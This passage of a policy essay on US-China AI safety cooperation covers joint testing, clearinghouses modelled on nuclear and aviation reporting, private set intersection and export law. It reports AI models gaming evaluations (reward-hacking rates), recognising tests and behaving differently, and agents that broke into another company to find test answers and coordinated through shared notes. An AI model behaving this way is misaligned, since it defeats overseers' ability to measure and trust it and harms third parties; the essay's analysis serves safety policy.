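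A private company that belongs to neither state can also do the kind of testing the Shanghai laboratory did. Gray Swan, a startup, runs the same tests on American and Chinese models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports Gray Swan's December 2026 results for reward hacking, or gaming the score. GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8 percent of cases across 25 scenarios, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent. Models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, as was one from the American company Nvidia, but two closed American models had even higher rates, Grok 4.7 at 50.9 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8 percent. At least for reward hacking, a model's country of origin predicts little. Gray Swan says it pays for the public assessments itself and controls the conclusions, though it also developed 12 new tests with Nvidia, whose models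 it rates.

### "Joint testing and possible regulation"

Chinese state media have raised the idea of joint tests between the two governments. Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, did so in a post that Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) dates to Sunday 30 August. The phrase "joint testing and possible regulation" comes from an English translation of the post by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. It also appears in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, published in September, before the two countries' talks.

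The post attacks Anthropic and sets two conditions for talks. Washington must distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition, and it must prove that any rules bind its own companies, which should undergo third-party audits. The joint testing would apply to "capabilities that could genuinely cause serious harm", which seems to follow from the first condition, since the two sides would test what is dangerous and leave the rest to the market. The quoted text doesn't specify who would test, on which models or in which country. Analysts widely read the post as a signal of Beijing's terms, but it came from an account linked to a broadcaster, so no ministry has to defend the idea.

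The Center for American Progress argues that the United States had already met most of the second condition, citing investigations of OpenAI by state attorneys general and an Illinois law that will require independent audits. But those audits begin only in January 2028, and the federal rules for reviewing models were secret when it wrote, so Beijing had grounds to disagree. The American case has improved since then, because California has sued OpenAI and the four outside evaluators have gained access to the company's systems. The think tank proposes that a working group of officials, scientists, companies and safety organisations explore what "joint testing" means. Washington would then consult its allies before seriously considering any joint arrangement with Beijing. The sentences the governments published on 25 and 26 September don't mention joint testing. The exchange on testing practices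 that Bessent expects would be an obvious place to raise it.

### Questions, answers and suspicious models

A good test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon contains much of what that person would need to know, particularly in the answer key. A lab can't send such a test to a rival, and in some cases it shouldn't keep it on an ordinary computer. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* recommends that the two countries share their testing methods but not the tests' content. For example, they might discuss a study in which people with different levels of training work in a secure laboratory on a harmless substitute for a dangerous agent, some with help from an AI model and some with published papers alone. The researchers then compare the two groups' speed and accuracy. Another team can copy this design without learning how to make anything dangerous. However, two labs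 that use different questions can't compare their scores exactly.

Sending the questions through a rival's API doesn't keep them private either, because the rival's servers can record them. American labs can avoid this problem by downloading Chinese weights and testing them, but Chinese labs can't download the weights of closed American models. Cyber tests are easier to share because they can use an invented company network with planted weaknesses instead of exposing a real one.

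Models can also recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. Today's models are probably better at telling them apart. A model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test will score well and then behave unexpectedly badly in real use.

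OpenAI met a mild case in 2025. Its testers told Claude Sonnet 4 to answer every wrong password with "Haha, nice try!" and then tried to trick it. The model's reasoning shows it suspected that the whole set-up was a manipulation, so it resisted the trick but also ignored the original instruction. Its suspicion changed the behaviour the test was supposed to measure. The agents of July 2026 went much further. They knew they were being tested and broke into another company to look for the answers.

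No test design can rule out a model pretending during a test, but some give the tester a better chance of noticing. Testers can make scenarios look less artificial by building them from recordings of real incidents. They can also read the model's private reasoning for remarks about being tested, or study its internal signals, as Goodfire's researchers do at OpenAI. A rival with API access usually can't do either, and the deeper access needed is what a lab least wants to give a competitor.

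The same conflict arises with the number of questions. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 1,000, a tester who runs 1,000 conversations has a 63 percent chance of seeing it at least once, and needs about 3,000 for a 95 percent chance. But every extra conversation gives the tester more text it could use to train its own model. Tests on the scale of Anthropic's largest in 2025 contain about 26,000 replies (16 in each of the 1,000 shorter conversations and 40 in each of the 250 longer ones). Most would be odd training material because they come from conversations about terrorism, delusions and fraud. Still, nobody can easily check a promise to delete them, and American labs already suspect Chinese labs of copying their models by training on their replies.

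Marketing is the most ordinary obstacle. A lab that finds a rival's model more dangerous than its own will want customers to know. The rival will expect this and refuse the test. OpenAI and Anthropic reduced the problem by exchanging drafts and not ranking the models precisely. An American and a Chinese lab could go further and publish only that they ran a test, how many serious faults they found and how many the developer has fixed.

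| Design | Dangerous questions | Models that recognise a test | Harvested answers | Results as marketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare published results | Avoided | Remains | Avoided | Remains, since the scores are public |
| Agreed set on one's own model | Remains, unless the labs use harmless substitutes | Remains, and gets worse if the questions leak | Avoided | Reduced by a joint statement |
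| Rival's public model | Avoided only with downloaded weights | Remains | Remains for closed models | Reduced by exchanging drafts |
| Unreleased model | Remains if the developer records the questions | Reduced if the tester sees the reasoning | Remains, and costs more | Avoided if the findings stay private |
| Guarded machine | Avoided | Remains | Avoided if only scores leave | Reduced if the contract limits what the labs may publish |

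Two labs that distrust each other would face the fewest insurmountable obstacles if each ran an agreed test set on its own models, provided that the questions were harmless. Impossible tasks would suit such a test well, since seemingly impossible ones helped to set off the July attack. For example, the test could ask an agent for a file that doesn't exist, on a network with an obvious security weakness. The labs would then compare how often their agents stop and report and how often they try to exploit the weakness. A lab could fake its score, but the test concerns accidents in its own systems, so it would be the first to suffer from any fault it hid.

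## Neutral intermediaries and clearinghouses

Some labs will refuse to call a rival directly, and some exchanges need a third party anyway, for example to host the guarded machine on which one lab tests another's model. The simplest intermediary is a relay that forwards a message and deletes its own copy. A clearinghouse also reads the reports, compares them and decides what to pass on.

Suppose a lab in Hangzhou notices that its agents leave each other notes in a shared tool, as OpenAI's agents did before the July attack. The lab could send a digitally signed report to a clearinghouse, which would check the signature, remove the lab's name and send the lesson to the other labs. They would know that a genuine lab had written the report, but not which one. A clearinghouse can also combine reports. One odd login attempt means little, but if five labs each report one from the same server, they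 have probably found an attacker. A clearinghouse might also hear from a manager at Alibaba who could not justify a call to OpenAI, since sending a form to an office in Geneva might be easier to defend.

Hiding the sender is much harder in an emergency. The most useful clue in the July attack was the name of an OpenAI server, which a clearinghouse would have had to remove to keep OpenAI anonymous. Even in less urgent reports, the small number of labs can help identify the sender. If twelve labs belong to a clearinghouse and a report describes agents that only three of them could have built, a reader has a one-in-three chance of guessing the sender.

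A go-between adds delay, because its staff have to read and check each message. It also gives spies a single place to steal every member's failure reports. Both labs have to trust its staff not to leak a report, favour one side or edit out important details. Nuclear operators and pilots have accepted these drawbacks for decades, in two systems that work quite differently.

### Reactor operators after Chernobyl

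The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 showed nuclear companies that an event at one plant affects the whole industry, according to the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO, 2026). On 15 May 1989, 150 organisations that ran nuclear plants in 31 countries signed WANO's charter in Moscow. They wanted faster exchange of information, direct contact between plant staff and a better public image, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Experts Unite to Prevent Future Accidents* (1989). A British minister told Parliament that the association was independent of government and that his department had sent nobody to the launch (Hansard, 1989). But the Soviet state owned its plants, so independence there could only mean that the state let its operators take part.

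The association began with visits. Within two years, staff from every nuclear plant in the former Soviet Union had been to a Western plant, and Western staff had been to every plant there, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power*. Many plants stayed in touch afterwards.

After an incident, an operator writes to one of WANO's regional centres, in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris or Tokyo. Staff there check that the report is clear and complete, then send it to all members. The operator can send a short notification before it knows the cause and a full analysis later. Two AI labs would need a similar pair of reports, an urgent notice and a later one on lessons learned. WANO can also ask every plant to act, as it did six days after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Within two months, every other nuclear plant in the world had sent a detailed response.

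Peer review is WANO's best-known service. *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* (Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen, 2003) describes a team with a leader, a deputy and two reviewers for each area of work, or 14 people for the six basic areas. Most of them work at other nuclear plants. They train for a week, then spend two weeks at the host plant, where they watch people work and meet the staff daily to check that they have understood what they saw. The leader presents the final report to the company's chief executive and the station manager. Other members may learn the general lessons, but the report stays confidential.

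The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN body, runs similar reviews, but governments agree to them and the results often become public. Wahlström and colleagues say this tends to produce diplomatic reports, while WANO's reviewers can be more open. This is plausible, although they relied on WANO's documents and conversations with its staff and did not compare actual reports. The cover of their own paper marks it as confidential, for project partners only, but anyone can now read it online. Somebody may have released it deliberately, but a lab should not expect a confidentiality label to protect a document for 20 years.

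Trust spread slowly. The first peer review took place at the Paks plant in Hungary in 1992, according to WANO's *Our History*. About half the world's plants had hosted one by early 2000, and all commercial plants had by the end of 2009. Plants now aim for a review every four years with a follow-up after two, according to WANO's *Peer Review*.

WANO has also survived a war between members' countries. Its Ukrainian members belonged to the Moscow centre, but after Russia invaded in 2022, WANO moved Ukraine's nuclear operator to the Paris centre, according to World Nuclear News' *Ukraine says Russian forces have left Chernobyl*. ChNPP, the organisation responsible for the Chernobyl plant, also switched to Paris, and said it valued membership for the support and exchange of information. If WANO had only had a Moscow office, the Ukrainians would have had to either leave or keep reporting to Moscow.

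China's nuclear companies take part too, so Beijing already accepts outside reviewers in a very sensitive industry. In 2012 WANO opened an office in Hong Kong to be near the region where companies were building the most reactors. World Nuclear News' *WANO to open branch office in China* reports that WANO's members voted in 2019 to open a branch in Shanghai. NucNet's *Organisation’s members operate around 450 nuclear units in over 30 countries* describes plans to run a full regional centre there.

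AI labs would find it harder to copy WANO because they compete for the same customers. A nuclear plant in Ohio loses no business if a plant in Ukraine learns how it organises maintenance. If OpenAI showed Alibaba's reviewers how it monitors a training run, the reviewers might also learn how to train a better model. AI has also not had an accident comparable to Chernobyl. The Hugging Face attack embarrassed OpenAI, but it did not persuade DeepSeek's managers that their own company's future depended on how OpenAI tests its agents.

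The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) has little power to enforce its advice. If a plant ignores a review, WANO can send it special reports, visit again, and finally confront the company's board. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American body on which WANO was modeled, gives each plant a rating that affects its insurance premiums. That institute works in one country with one regulator, so an American and Chinese body for AI would be closer to WANO and would probably have to rely on embarrassing labs that ignored its advice.

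Confidential reviews can also leave gaps that outsiders cannot see. Until Fukushima, WANO's reviewers mainly looked at how people ran plants, not how engineers had designed them. WANO said the accident "was not a failure of WANO", but admitted gaps in its work. Members then extended the reviews to some design questions and to severe accidents, and agreed to nearly triple the staff for each reactor. An AI version of WANO could reduce this risk by publishing the list of subjects it reviews, even if it kept the findings secret.

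### Why pilots write to NASA

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction on the approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain. All 92 people aboard died. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). *Secret is safe*, from the American pilots' association AOPA, adds that United had also told the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which said it didn't know what to do with the information.

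The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up its own safety reporting programme in 1975. It received no reports in six months, according to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. Pilots were afraid to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, and their union said someone else had to receive the reports. The FAA asked NASA to do it, because NASA did aviation research but had no power to punish anyone. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976, and Billings, one of its founders, counted 1,464 reports in the first quarter. The change of recipient may not explain the whole increase, because an FAA official had also insisted on strong protection from punishment.

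Federal rules bar the FAA from using a report to punish anyone, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime (NASA, 2016). A pilot who sends a report within ten days can also avoid a penalty for a violation that the FAA discovers in some other way. The violation must have been unintentional, and the FAA must not have found another by the same pilot in the previous five years.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out what happens to a report:

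- Two analysts screen it within five working days. If it describes a hazard, they can send an alert, without names, to an organisation that is able to fix the problem.
- Staff combine reports about the same event into one record. An analyst may phone the person who wrote in to clear up details.
- They remove everything that identifies the reporter and return the top strip of the form as proof that the report arrived.
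- The checked record goes into a public database, and staff destroy the original.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has collected more than 2.3 million reports in 50 years and sent over 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) says only about 7 percent of reports reach the online database. ASRS cannot order anyone to act. When pilots complained that mirrors at a solar power plant in the California desert were blinding them, ASRS sent an alert, and the complaints declined after the plant changed the mirrors' position.

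NASA says that its Aviation Safety Reporting System has never revealed the identity of anyone who filed a report. A serious breach would probably have become known over so many years, but confidentiality also depends on contractors. According to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, 28 employees of the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton staffed the system around 2018. For an AI clearinghouse, both governments would want to know who employed the analysts as well as which institution officially ran it.

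NASA's *ASRS* also credits an advisory committee of people from across aviation, who helped design the system and then recommended it to their unions and colleagues. It warns that reporting systems inside a single company may hide information that would help competitors or raise legal costs. It concedes that voluntary reports are not a representative sample, so a rise in reports doesn't prove that flying has become more dangerous.

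An AI clearinghouse could use most of this procedure, but it would have more trouble keeping reports anonymous because there are only a few frontier labs. ASRS received 8,846 reports in February 2026 alone, more than half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots, so any one pilot is hard to identify. To make labs harder to identify, the clearinghouse could collect reports for three months and publish only the lessons that at least two labs had sent, but this would hold back anything that only one lab had noticed.

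Immunity would also be harder to arrange. The FAA could waive its own penalties, but an AI clearinghouse would need similar promises from authorities in two countries. Even then, a rule copied from ASRS would not cover the July attack, since breaking into another company's servers may be a crime. The rule might cover what OpenAI's staff saw in May, when agents were misusing a message board and no outsider had reported harm. Companies are least likely to admit near misses like that one, so even limited immunity would be useful.

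ASRS also works too slowly for an emergency. Its analysts have five working days to screen a report, while the attack on Hugging Face lasted three days. To carry urgent warnings, a clearinghouse would need a separate desk, open day and night, that passes on messages before analysing them.

### Who could host one

A host has to be acceptable to both governments, employ people who understand the reports, and be legally able to refuse when a court or security agency asks for its files. None of the candidates below is publicly known to have offered to handle reports between American and Chinese labs. The ratings are judgments based on what each candidate already does.

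| Host | Acceptable to both states | Technically able | Legally able to keep secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Possibly | Yes, with some new staff | Only with a specific legal guarantee |
| Switzerland | Probably | It would have to recruit | Yes, if the government grants immunity |
| A UN body | China probably, the United States doubtful | Scientists, but no duty desk | Yes, through UN immunity |
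| World AI Cooperation Organization | China only | Unproven | Doubtful in Shanghai |
| Frontier Model Forum | United States only | Yes | Not from American courts |
| Private non-profit | Depends on its funders | Varies | Weak without immunity |

Singapore has the most relevant technical experience of the neutral states, because it led the joint test of AI safeguards in ten languages. But China did not help found the network behind that test, so Beijing might ask for a share in running the clearinghouse. Singapore would also need to promise that its police and intelligence services would not access the clearinghouse's files.

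Geneva hosted the unofficial talks of 2023 and the two governments' AI meeting in 2024, so diplomats from both sides are familiar with it as a venue. Swiss law allows the government to grant international bodies immunity, which can protect their archives from being searched. A clearinghouse would probably need this immunity, because an ordinary Swiss office would have to obey a court order. The clearinghouse would also have to hire engineers whom both countries' labs trusted, but any good candidate may have worked for one of those labs.

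UN bodies already have immunity, but their current AI work is not meant for secret reports. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion among unnamed policy experts, who noted that the UN's scientific panel has a three-year mandate and that its Global Dialogue on AI Governance is due to meet only once more. The panel has 40 members and declines to recommend policies because its leaders fear that doing so would politicise its evidence. This restraint would suit a clearinghouse, but the mandate would be too short, since labs would want to know who would hold their secrets after it expired. American support is also doubtful. According to Roytburg, President Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

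China's World AI Cooperation Organization is the most formal of these proposals, but it has a different purpose. Chinese officials present it as a way to spread AI and deepen cooperation on innovation. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that no Western country had joined, and that some speakers thought it offered more optics than commitments. The organization's planned headquarters is in Shanghai, so an American lab would have to assume that Chinese officials could read its reports. Pakistan, a founding member, has also warned against using safety to justify denying countries technology, so the members may not welcome a body that keeps information from most of them.

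The Frontier Model Forum already runs the American developers' information-sharing agreement, and its members understand the material better than any diplomat, but it is not neutral. A Chinese lab that reported to it would be admitting safety problems to an association of its American competitors, and US authorities could demand the files.

A private non-profit could start soonest because it needs neither a treaty nor a vote. The Shaikh Group organised the Geneva talks of 2023, and *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) traces the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua back to 2019. These groups hold meetings, which is easier than keeping a list of unfixed failures secure. Their funding can also undermine their neutrality. Brookings discloses unrestricted donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and a Chinese lab would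 notice them even though Brookings says they don't influence its work.

A US executive order of 2 June 2026 directs the Treasury to create a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, where companies can voluntarily coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The Treasury also leads the AI talks with China, so it could pass a warning from an American lab to Beijing. But Chinese labs are unlikely to report to the clearinghouse, because the Treasury enforces sanctions against foreign companies.

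WANO's structure suggests a better arrangement than a single host. American labs could report to the Forum, and Chinese labs to a desk in China, perhaps at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. A small office in Geneva or Singapore would connect the two and receive only the reports that each desk had agreed to release. This would also suit China's 2021 rules on software flaws, because the Chinese desk could receive reports of flaws that a Chinese lab is not allowed to send abroad, and hold them until the patch was out. However, every message would pass through three offices, so labs would still need a faster route for reporting AI agents that had escaped control.

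### Comparing attack signs without showing them

Giving an intermediary less information reduces what anyone can steal from it. Two labs can use a method called private set intersection to compare lists of attack signs, such as server names and codes for stolen credentials, without showing the full lists to each other or to a third party. Each lab learns which of its entries are also on the other's list.

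The example below uses small numbers. A lab in San Francisco has five signs and a lab in Hangzhou has four, and they have two signs in common. Both labs use the same one-way function to turn each sign into a number. San Francisco then picks 3 as its secret power, and Hangzhou picks 5. To lock a number, a lab raises it to its secret power, divides the result by 107 and keeps the remainder.

| Sign | Held by | Number | After its holder's lock | After both locks |
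|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server name A | San Francisco | 12 | 16 | 83 |
| Stolen key B | Both | 25 | 3 in San Francisco, 56 in Hangzhou | 29 |
| Account name C | San Francisco | 31 | 45 | 98 |
| Harmful file D | Both | 38 | 88 in San Francisco, 63 in Hangzhou | 95 |
| Server name E | San Francisco | 58 | 51 | 6 |
| Account name F | Hangzhou | 70 | 68 | 66 |
| Stolen key G | Hangzhou | 74 | 71 | 103 |

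The stolen key B has the number 25. San Francisco cubes it to get 15,625, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 107. Hangzhou then raises 3 to the fifth power to get 243, which leaves a remainder of 29. Hangzhou also has the key, so it raises 25 to the fifth power and gets a remainder of 56. San Francisco cubes 56 and also gets a remainder of 29. The order makes no difference because both routes raise 25 to the fifteenth power.

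The San Francisco lab sends the Hangzhou lab its locked list: 16, 3, 45, 88, 51. The Hangzhou lab adds its own lock and returns 83, 29, 98, 95, 6 in the same order. It also sends its own locked list, 56, 63, 68, 71, to which the San Francisco lab adds its lock, returning 29, 95, 66, 103 in the same order. Both double-locked lists contain 29 and 95. The San Francisco lab can see that these match the second and fourth signs on its list, the stolen key and the harmful file, and the Hangzhou lab can see that they match the first and second signs on its own.

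San Francisco also sees 66 and 103, but it cannot turn them back into signs without Hangzhou's secret power. It could try every possible power with numbers this small, so real systems use numbers far too large for that. Each lab also learns how long the other's list is, unless the other adds random entries to hide it. Whichever lab finishes first could refuse to return the other's list. A go-between can prevent this by collecting both finished lists and releasing them together, and it would hold only locked numbers.

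Private set intersection protects guessable signs better than a plain list of one-way codes. There are about 4.3 billion IPv4 internet addresses, and a computer can quickly work out the code for every one, so a rival could decode a plain list. With private set intersection, a lab can test a guess only by putting it on its own list. If the labs allow 10,000 entries per exchange, testing every address would take about 430,000 exchanges. But the limit won't stop a lab from checking one particular server, which takes only one entry.

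A more ordinary problem is that the labs miss a match when their entries differ slightly. If one lab ends a server's name with a full stop and the other doesn't, the one-way function turns the two names into unrelated numbers. An attacker can exploit this by changing one character in a harmful file before each attack. The labs can agree on a standard way to write each sign. They can also enter broader signs, such as a whole block of addresses, but these produce more false matches and are easier to guess.

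A lab can also enter signs that it has never seen. In the most worrying case, a spy agency that has broken into American companies could make a lab in its own country enter the agency's server addresses to learn whether anyone has noticed. A match would show that the American lab had found the servers, and the spies could move to new ones before anyone blocked the old ones. American agencies could do the same through an American lab.

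To make this harder, each lab could give the go-between a dated fingerprint of its log entries before the exchange, then show the entries behind any sign that matched. An agency with enough time could forge the log entries too. Labs should therefore leave out signs from any attack they suspect a government carried out, and treat a match on the rest as a reason to call each other before they block anything.

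## What the law of each country allows a lab to say

If two labs find the same sign of an attack on both their lists, they still have to consult their lawyers before discussing it. US export law restricts transfers of technology, so a plain warning seldom raises a legal problem, but sharing source code or a training method might. Chinese law restricts information that touches on national security so broadly that even a short factual reply could endanger the engineer who sends it. Antitrust law becomes a problem mainly if the labs agree on what they will build or release.

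### What counts as an export

The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces, cover goods, software and technology. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an article by the law firm Mayer Brown, quotes the underlying statute, which defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of something. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, information outside that definition is not subject to the regulations. The San Francisco engineer's first message gives times, network addresses and whether her agents have stopped. Nobody needs these to build or run a model, so the message is probably outside the regulations.

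The technical call an hour later is riskier. If she explains how her lab trains its agents, to help her counterpart understand why they escaped, she may be passing on technology. A conversation counts as a release, and so does letting a foreigner look at source code. If she speaks to a Chinese visitor in San Francisco instead, the release is a "deemed export" to his most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The same rule covers a Chinese colleague at her own company, unless he has a green card.

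BIS keeps a control list of sensitive items and labels anything else subject to the regulations EAR99. A company can usually send EAR99 technology to China without a licence, unless the recipient or the intended use is restricted. No entry on the list now names frontier models, but some entries cover tools for breaking into computers and the technology behind them. Since 2021 these entries have made an exception for people who share details to fix a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident, as long as the recipient is responsible for the repair or for coordinating it. A Chinese company whose servers the agents have entered clearly qualifies as a recipient, but a lab that only might know the servers' owner is less certain to qualify.

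Company lawyers are cautious because a company can face a civil fine for an honest mistake, and a person who wilfully breaks the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years.

### Published and shared research

Published information is outside the regulations, whoever reads it. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* counts anything posted on a website open to the public, or distributed without limits at an open conference, as published. Hugging Face's public notice of 16 July could therefore reach every lab in China without a licence. The exclusion also covers a manuscript sent to reviewers, or to researchers doing fundamental research, if its authors intend to make it public. On this basis, OpenAI could probably have shown a draft of its August report to scientists at the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

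A separate exclusion covers fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Suppose OpenAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory run the same safety tests and plan to publish everything. The exclusion covers their results even before publication, but not any proprietary tools or model access they give each other for the work. Anything a lab later decides to keep to itself loses the protection.

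Lawyers could disagree about whether research still counts as intended for publication when a lab screens it for dangerous details. Under the regulations, research keeps that status if it is reviewed only to protect patents or a sponsor's proprietary information, or if it goes through voluntary review by the US government. The regulations don't mention a company's own safety review, so a cautious lawyer would treat whatever the review removes as restricted.

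American and Chinese labs have more freedom when they write a common standard. Technology they share for this purpose is outside the regulations if it is EAR99 and they intend to publish the standard. Engineers from both countries could use this exclusion to agree on the fields of an incident form, its severity levels and the meaning of "loss of control".

Encryption can make it easier for labs to use go-betweens. US law doesn't treat sending technology abroad as an export if it is encrypted to US standards, only the sender and the intended recipient can decrypt it, and the sender doesn't deliberately store it in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. An American lab could therefore store encrypted files in Geneva but not, under this rule, in Shanghai. The guarded machine for testing a rival's model is a harder case because it has to decrypt the weights to run them.

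### When the receiver is on the Entity List

The Entity List names foreign organisations that the US government considers a threat to its security or foreign policy. In January 2025 a rule in the Federal Register (2025) added Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology, the company now called Z.ai, along with several affiliates. The stated reason was that their AI research advances China's military modernisation. Anyone sending them an item subject to US export regulations now needs a licence, and officials review applications with a presumption of denial.

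This bars American labs from sending Z.ai EAR99 technology, which they can usually send to DeepSeek freely. The exception for incident response probably doesn't help, because it removes information from the control list but not from the regulations. American labs can still share published reports, research results intended for publication, work on standards, and warnings that contain no technology. They therefore face the tightest legal limits with Z.ai, a fellow signer of the Seoul commitments.

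The list restricts what Americans send but not what they receive. Z.ai can warn OpenAI about a danger without an American licence, and Hugging Face could use Z.ai's published model to analyse the July attack. OpenAI's lawyers would have to review OpenAI's reply to a warning, particularly if it explained how the company had fixed the same fault.

DeepSeek could be added to the list at short notice. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel had approved its addition by June, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The committee that runs the list can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. Two labs could therefore spend a year setting up a channel, then suddenly need a licence for much of what they planned to send.

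On 23 November the Commerce Department listed Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, over the possible diversion of advanced chips, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*. Alibaba called the listing erroneous. BIS's ownership rule, which it had suspended until 9 November, extends restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed entity, but not to that entity's parent. The restrictions should therefore not affect Alibaba's own Qwen team, but they would affect an engineer employed by Apex.

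### Model weights and the restrictions of June 2026

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added an entry for the weights of certain advanced models to the control list. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the entry stayed on the list until a new rule removed it on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule mainly concerns Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, and the official announcement by BIS (2026) doesn't mention weights.

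Even after the removal, labs cannot freely send closed weights. The weights may still be subject to the regulations as unlisted software or technology, which would rule out sending them to Z.ai. The Commerce Department can also require a licence by writing to a single company. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered users in every country, foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

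A second letter on 26 June let what Lutnick called "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). The restrictions had lasted 18 days.

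Lawyers still dispute whether the department had the authority. In the Mondaq article, Mayer Brown's lawyers call it novel to treat an AI model itself as a controlled item or to treat access to it as an export. BIS concluded in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought BIS lacked that power. The department based the June letter partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the rule worldwide. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) asks whether the export would be the weights, the act of running the model, or the capability.

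Whether API access is an export matters for reciprocal testing. If it is, an American lab that opens a test account for Alibaba is exporting its model, and the government can stop it by letter. Under the older BIS opinions, Alibaba's testers would receive only the model's answers, and the lab would need to worry only about answers that contain controlled technology.

The episode may also discourage labs from reporting each other's flaws. Reddie traces it to an Amazon researcher who found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, a finding that reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Anthropic said the problem was narrow and that other models already on the market could do the same things. Hoefer notes that a security researcher who saw the work described it as defensive research, not a jailbreak. The report of this one weakness still led to a worldwide shutdown. Labs may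 now hesitate to tell anyone about a serious jailbreak in their own models, especially a Chinese rival, because Washington could be further alarmed that the rival had the details.

### What an engineer in Hangzhou may answer

Chinese law poses little difficulty for an engineer who only listens, because its main prohibitions concern what he provides to foreigners. He can take the call, write down the addresses and check them against his own logs, but he begins to take on legal risk when he replies.

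China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars companies from sending "important data" abroad without a government security assessment. Illegal transfers can bring fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). Rules from 2024 let a company assume that its data is not "important" unless the authorities have told it otherwise or published a notice classifying the data that way. Ordinary logs from a cloud server are therefore probably safe to send, but logs from a power company's network may not be.

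The same law forbids anyone in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. OpenAI is neither, but it might pass the reply to the FBI or receive a subpoena for it. An American lab that routinely copies its government on messages should therefore do so only for the messages it sends, and tell the Chinese lab beforehand what will happen to the replies.

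State-secrets law is more dangerous because the penalties are severe. China's criminal code punishes anyone who illegally gives state secrets or "intelligence" to a foreign organisation, with life imprisonment in the most serious cases. A 2001 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court defines intelligence as matters concerning national security and interests that are not yet public or should not be. The counter-espionage law, revised in 2023, also covers "other documents, data, materials or items" related to national security, even if they are unclassified.

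Suppose the engineer in San Francisco asks whether her agents reached anything sensitive. Her counterpart can probably tell her if they entered a hospital's booking system. But if they entered a grid operator's control room, saying so would reveal to an American company a weakness in Chinese infrastructure that the government has not made public, which could be a crime. If he refused to answer only in cases like this, she could infer the answer from his refusal, so he needs a standing rule not to identify victims. He can still ask her for more addresses or tell her that he has passed the warning on.

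It is hard to estimate how often Chinese authorities would punish such a reply. They might well welcome a call that protected a Chinese hospital. But the law's wording lets security officials decide after the fact, so an engineer cannot know how they will judge the reply. Staff at a state-backed institute, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, face more legal risk than staff at a private company if they also work on classified projects.

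Technical help from a Chinese lab may also need an export licence, because China has its own list of technologies that require one, and the list includes some AI technologies. China's 2021 rules on software flaws also prohibit the lab from describing an undisclosed flaw to a foreign lab that doesn't make the affected product.

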